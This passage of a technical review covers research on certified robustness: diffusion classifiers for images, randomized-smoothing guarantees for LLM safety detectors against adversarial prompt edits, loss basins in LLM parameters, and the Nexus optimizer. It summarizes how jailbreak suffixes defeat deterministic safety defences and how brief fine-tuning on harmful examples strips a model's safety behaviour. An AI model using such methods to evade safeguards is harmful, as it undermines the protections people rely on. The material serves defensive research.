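| Dataset and method | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original smoothing | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
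| CIFAR-10, DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, noised diffusion classifier | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet, DensePure | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet, noised diffusion classifier | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain over DensePure is about six points at the two smaller radii and almost disappears at radius 1. DensePure benefited from extra training data and ten times as many noisy copies. The ImageNet lead is larger, but the images were only 64 by 64 pixels because no suitable diffusion model was available for the usual 256 by 256. The cleaning methods also had to use small classifiers without extra data, and Chen and colleagues note that these methods lost their usual advantage under these conditions.

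These guarantees do not confirm RDC's 75.67% robust accuracy, because changes within the 8/255 limit can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 1.74, which is larger than every radius in the table.

The guarantees also require an enormous amount of computation. The number of network runs per image is the number of noisy copies times the number of noise levels times the number of labels. The paper gives this as 10⁸ to 10⁹ for CIFAR-10, although 10,000 copies, 100 to 1,000 levels and ten labels would give only 10⁷ to 10⁸.

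Chen and colleagues found two ways to reduce the computation required. Using the same noise for every label makes the comparison fairer, so as few as eight noise levels can be enough. Dropping unlikely labels early helps when there are many labels. By their account, these changes cut the method's computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet without weakening the guarantees.

### Later tests and cheaper methods

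Much of the later research on diffusion classifiers aims to reduce the computation they need. *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise optimised for classification. This gave 3.19% higher accuracy on ImageNet than averaging over five random noises and took about a quarter of the time, but the comparison did not include adversarial attacks. *BiGain* (2026), which speeds up diffusion models that both generate and classify, also discards unlikely labels in stages.

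Mei, Dong and Xu (2025) redesigned the classifier in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*. They assign each label a fixed artificial image and train a small diffusion model to turn a photograph into its label's image in four steps. The model needs little enough computation to be tested on all of CIFAR-10's test images, and they criticise RDC for relying on a subset. Its robust accuracy depended heavily on the attack, falling from 84.8% under PGD, a common attack, to 59.9% under AutoAttack. Their table lists RDC with the same numbers that the RDC paper reported for an early version of the method, so they apparently did not retest it.

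*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 82.81% robust accuracy for a diffusion classifier trained on adversarial images. It used a larger ℓ∞ limit than RDC (0.05 rather than 8/255) and a different diffusion model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Research on guarantees has moved towards methods that need no label-by-label comparison. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues, including Chen's adviser Jun Zhu, trained a single network to classify each noisy copy of an image in one run. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3 points higher than that of an earlier method that cleans images before classifying them, and it used about one eighty-fifth of the computation. They also report that DensePure took up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing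 Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves the cleaning approach by training the classifier to be robust to the distortions that cleaning introduces.

Researchers still disagree about how to test defences that involve randomness, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. RobustBench, the standard ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes these defences because attacks tailored to them often succeed, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) by Huang, Chen and Lin. (This Chen is Shang-Tse Chen of National Taiwan University.) The paper adds that diffusion classifiers are impractical to test fully on datasets such as ImageNet because of their label-by-label comparison. It also reports that more careful testing substantially lowered the measured robust accuracy of the method in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*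 (2025), which needs less computation and trains a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features.

Their own method uses those features only to guide adversarial training, so the finished classifier runs at normal speed. Its accuracy was 72.03% under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit and 95.13% without an attack. RDC's 75.67% is still higher, but adversarial training has closed part of the gap, and the resulting classifier takes far less computation to run. RDC's lead is larger under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, at 82.03% against 73.68%, although an adversarially trained model that targets ℓ2 attacks had already reached 84.77% in Chen's tests.

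## Language models: guarantees, loss basins and pretraining, 2025 to 2026

### A knapsack for random edits

Chen's guarantees for image classifiers rely on adding Gaussian noise to pixel values. This method does not apply directly to language models, because they process text as tokens (words or fragments of words), which cannot change by a small amount. A defender can instead randomly mask or swap tokens in the prompt and average the model's answers over many edited copies. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculate what this averaging can guarantee.

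The paper appeared in January 2025, and the team has since revised it. When the team attacked existing defences, most of those that treat a given prompt the same way every time had nearly 0% robustness on 50 harmful requests. Randomised defences did much better, but Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can make weaknesses harder for an attacker to find without removing them.

The guarantee applies to a safety detector, here a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The detector gives each edited copy of the prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the defender flags the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold. An attacker tries to push the average below the threshold by changing a few tokens.

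The defender knows the average score for the original prompt, but not how the detector would score every possible copy, so the calculation assumes the pattern of scores that would help the attacker most. Suppose the original prompt has an average score of 0.9 and the possible copies fall into three groups, with the probabilities in the table.

| Group | Probability, original prompt | Probability, altered prompt | Share of group used | Added to altered prompt's score |
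|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | all | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | all | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | half | 0.25 |

The attacker benefits most if the high scores belong to copies that become rare once the prompt changes. Group A can account for 0.5 of the original 0.9 while adding only 0.2 to the altered prompt's score. Group B accounts for another 0.3 and adds 0.3. The last 0.1 has to come from group C, and the half of the group needed to supply it adds 0.25. The altered prompt therefore scores at least 0.75, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it.

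This is a fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag to a given weight with the lowest total value, taking part of an item if necessary. The weight of a group is its probability under the original prompt, and its value is its probability under the altered one. Taking the groups with the lowest ratio of value to weight first gives the exact answer. The average alone cannot guarantee more than 0.75, because a detector with this pattern of scores could exist. If the detector can only answer yes or no, the items become indivisible and the guarantee may be stronger, but the reported results all use the fractional version.

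A real prompt has far too many possible copies to list, so the team derived formulas for groups of copies with the same ratio. Masking needs only two groups. Suppose the original and altered prompts differ in d tokens, and the defender masks each token with probability β. With probability β^d, the masks cover all the differences and the two prompts give identical copies. Every other copy of the original shows at least one token that the attacker replaced, so the altered prompt could never produce it. If p is the original prompt's average score, the altered prompt scores at least

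p − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.1, even a perfect score of 1 guarantees only 0.1 after one changed token and 0.01 after two. Swapping tokens for random others gives a guarantee at least as strong for the same average score, under a mild limit on β, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

Early versions of the paper proposed a defence called DiffTextPure, which randomly edits a prompt and then uses a pretrained language model to repair it. The latest version focuses on evaluating existing defences. In it, the team credits the core of the guarantee to earlier work on randomized smoothing, which compared outcomes by the same ratio. The team's contribution is the knapsack formulation and the formulas for the two kinds of token edit. The latest version has a note that it was reviewed on OpenReview, a public reviewing site, but does not list a journal or conference.

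### The size of the guarantees

For a detector built on GPT-4o, the guarantee covers an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt when the defender swaps tokens at random, and 2.00 when the defender masks them instead. With Vicuna-7B, the weakest model, random swaps give 1.02. These guarantees are small compared with the attacks in the same paper, which add 20 tokens, and they do not cover inserted or deleted tokens.

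A much larger radius would not always make sense. If the harm in a request depends on two tokens, replacing both can make it harmless, and a correct detector should stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues annotated the test requests by hand and estimated that this limits the radius to 2.12 tokens on average. The guarantee for GPT-4o is close to that limit, but only because the requests are short. When the team repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, while the guarantee for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62. Random edits hit important words as often as unimportant ones, which wastes much of the information in a longer prompt.

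The detector's threshold is a more serious weakness. The defender flags a prompt if its average score reaches 0.000046, which for a yes-or-no detector means about one harmful verdict in 22,000 edited copies. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero in the six configurations the team checked, because under the masking formula even a perfect score guarantees no more than 0.1 after a single change. The team chose the threshold using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of test conversations, but did not measure the false alarm rate independently. The calculation also uses a million edited copies per prompt.

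The paper's other main result is a guaranteed radius of 6.41 tokens for a Llama-3-8B detector, in a setting modelled on attacks that add text to the end of a prompt. The defender leaves the first ten tokens unchanged, appends 20 copies of a padding string and randomly edits tokens in the rest. The guarantee covers about six replaced tokens within the edited region, but not arbitrary added text. Editing every token in that region makes the radius infinite, because the detector then has information only from the fixed opening. This gives no real protection, since words added later can change what the request means.

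### Basins in parameter space

The knapsack calculation also reproduces the Gaussian formula behind Chen's image guarantees. In another 2025 paper, the team applied that formula to a model's parameters instead of its input. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, try to explain why fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can damage abilities that a model already has. The paper is a retitled version of the loss landscape study mentioned earlier, and appeared at ICLR in 2026. One of its examples comes from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that a single pass over Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The basin paper mistakenly attributes these figures to Llama-2-7B.)

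The team took the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, added Gaussian noise to all their parameters, and retested them at increasing noise levels. The benchmarks were MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics problems, HumanEval for programming and AdvBench for refusing harmful requests.

Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score remained at 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001, and the mathematics score remained at 0.84 up to 0.0015. The programming score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise scale of 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005, and to zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Its width varies with the ability and the model. The safety basin is narrower in Mistral than in Llama or Qwen, and larger models have wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5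 had no clear basin, while the 32-billion version's was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

A few random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so the team also ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score unchanged at a scale of 0.01. That result is hard to reconcile with the raw scores, in which safety stays constant only up to a scale of 0.001. The paper also gives the noise scale for a later calculation as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The evidence that a flat region exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact width.

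When the team searched for the most damaging of the remaining directions, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Both results can hold because a random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any particular direction, or roughly one part in 84,000 for seven billion parameters.

One objection is that the basin comes from the scoring. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a model can become less sure of a correct answer without losing points until another answer overtakes it. When the team measured likelihood instead, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. They reply that right-or-wrong scoring is a legitimate loss, and that more than a threshold is involved, because inside the basin the model often words its solution differently but still reaches the correct answer. This shows that the outputs do change within the basin, but the basin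 still depends on the scoring, and a model may be losing confidence long before its benchmark score changes.

### Fine-tuning and wider basins

Fine-tuning moves a model in a direction that depends on the training data. The team compared three cases on Qwen2.5-7B by following the line from the original parameters to the fine-tuned ones and beyond:

- Qwen's own long-context version stood for further training on similar data. Along this line the scores behaved much as they did under random noise.
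- One pass over Alpaca represented training on somewhat different data. The basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- Ten steps of training on harmful examples from AdvBench destroyed the safety score quickly, but left general knowledge, mathematics and programming intact.

According to the abstract, harmful fine-tuning moves a model in nearly worst-case directions. The AdvBench result supports this only for safety, because the worst-case direction destroyed every ability. The Alpaca result weakens the team's argument that well-meant fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise, since Alpaca training did more damage at the same distance.

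Chen and colleagues then use randomized smoothing to bound the damage from any fine-tuning. Let p be the model's average score under noise of scale σ, and let D be the ℓ2 norm of the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters. The average score under the same noise after fine-tuning is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If p = 0.9 and D equals σ, the bound is 0.61. A basin twice as wide gives the same protection over twice the distance.

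The bound holds in every direction, including the worst, but it is useful only for very small changes to the parameters. With σ = 0.003, shifting each of seven billion parameters by one millionth gives D of about 0.08, or 28 times σ, and the guaranteed score is practically zero. Random noise of scale 0.003 moves the same model a distance of about 250. The team calls the guarantee loose in the paper. They extend the argument to altered prompts by treating a swapped token as a change to the model's first layer. They present this as a heuristic, and it covers only swaps between tokens with very similar internal representations, such as a word with and without a leading space.

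To widen the basin, the team trained with an optimizer called GO, which adds Gaussian noise to the parameters before calculating each update. They pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with GO and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. The model learned more slowly at first than one trained with the standard optimizer, but nearly caught up. It withstood noise better and lost less of its earlier ability in fine-tuning than models trained with sharpness-aware minimization or a form of dropout, which randomly disrupts the network during training. This is the best evidence that wider basins are useful in practice. However, the model was much smaller than the ones whose basins the team had measured, and the team calls its work preliminary.

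### Nexus and the closeness of minima

The basin paper studies flatness, one of two properties that Chen had used to make attacks transfer. *Nexus*, the 2026 paper from Chen's work at ByteDance Seed, studies the other, closeness. A language model pretrains on many sources, such as web text, mathematics and code. Training minimises the average loss over all of them, but the resulting parameters may lie near the best point for each source or be a compromise between best points that are far apart. Chen and colleagues argue that parameters near each source's best point do better on new tasks, even when the pretraining loss is the same.

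They prove this for a simple case. Each source's loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature a, and all the bowls are equally deep. The sources' minima are scattered around a common centre, at an average squared distance of σ². If the model trains on K sources and a new task comes from the same distribution, its expected loss on that task exceeds its expected training loss by

aσ²/K.

With a = 2 and K = 10, a model with σ² = 1 and bowls that bottom out at a loss of 1 has an expected training loss of 1.9 and an expected loss of 2.1 on a new task. A model with σ² = 0.5 and bowls that bottom out at 1.45 has the same expected training loss, but its expected loss on a new task is 2.0. This benefit shrinks as sources are added. With K = 50, the gaps between training loss and new-task loss would be 0.04 and 0.02 instead of 0.2 and 0.1. The theorem also assumes that new tasks resemble the training sources,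 which is not always true of benchmarks.

Finding each source's minimum during training would take far too long, so Nexus encourages their gradients to agree, much as Chen's attack on image classifiers did. Ordinary training calculates gradients for several small batches of text at the same parameters, adds them up and makes one update. Nexus instead works on a copy of the model:

1. It takes a small step of fixed length for one batch, then calculates the next batch's gradient from the new position, and so on.
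2. It passes the copy's total movement to a standard optimizer, AdamW, in place of the usual gradient.
3. AdamW updates the main model, and the copy starts again from there.

As in that attack, taking the steps one after another favours gradients that point the same way. This effect disappears when each update uses only one batch. In a matching test, the team gave AdamW fixed-length gradients without the inner loop and saw no benefit.

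The length of the inner step controls how strongly training pushes the gradients to align. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the best of four settings raised average benchmark accuracy from 37.1% to 40.2%. A step four times as long aligned the gradients further but raised the pretraining loss, and accuracy fell to 37.7%.

### Results and limits of Nexus

In the main comparison on the 3-billion-parameter model, Nexus and AdamW reached nearly the same pretraining loss (1.602 and 1.606), but Nexus's loss was 0.012 lower on text from outside the training distribution. Its average accuracy gain across eight benchmarks grew steadily with model size, from 0.8 points at 130 million parameters to 3.2 points at the largest size.

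The headline result, a gain of 15 points on GSM8K, comes from only one training setup. The next table shows accuracy in per cent for the same model in three setups, with AdamW first and Nexus second. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training setup | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 44 → 59 | 32 → 40 | 32.8 → 29.6 | 37.1 → 40.3 |
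| Twice as much text | 54 → 62 | 33 → 33 | 23.4 → 20.3 | 38.0 → 41.7 |
| Cosine learning rate schedule | 60 → 59 | 32 → 41 | 26.6 → 30.5 | 41.0 → 43.4 |

The average score improves by two to four points each time, but results on individual benchmarks vary widely. Changing the learning rate schedule alone raised AdamW's GSM8K score by 16 points, slightly more than Nexus did in the main experiment. The average gain therefore summarizes the method better than the GSM8K figure.

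The AdamW baseline appears fair. The team took its settings from an extensive earlier search by other researchers, checked that halving or doubling the learning rate did not help, and used the same settings for Nexus. Muon, a newer optimizer they also tested, raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over AdamW by reaching a lower pretraining loss. Nexus raised accuracy more with almost no change in that loss, which supports the claim that pretraining loss alone does not determine how useful a model is. Hong Liu and colleagues had already argued this in 2023.

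The measurements give weaker support for closeness as the explanation. The distance from the trained model to the nearest minimum fell by only 2.7% for GSM8K and by less than 1% for most other benchmarks. GSM8K had the largest accuracy gain, yet its gradients agreed slightly less with the training gradients under Nexus than under AdamW. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minima remain far from a common point.

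Nexus also seems to help most with scarce kinds of data. When the team raised the share of mathematics in the training text from 10% to 70%, the gain in mathematics shrank and the gain in general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. This could help developers who cannot easily find the best mixture of data.

The method needs almost no extra computation, because the number of passes through the network stays the same. It needs memory for the second copy of the model, although developers can move that copy off the main processors. A bigger practical limit is that Nexus does not yet work with Muon. It performed worse with Muon than with AdamW. The main training text and the out-of-distribution test text are internal to ByteDance, so outside researchers cannot repeat the main experiment exactly. The team ran further tests on public data but gives them less weight, because that data contained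 some of the benchmark questions.
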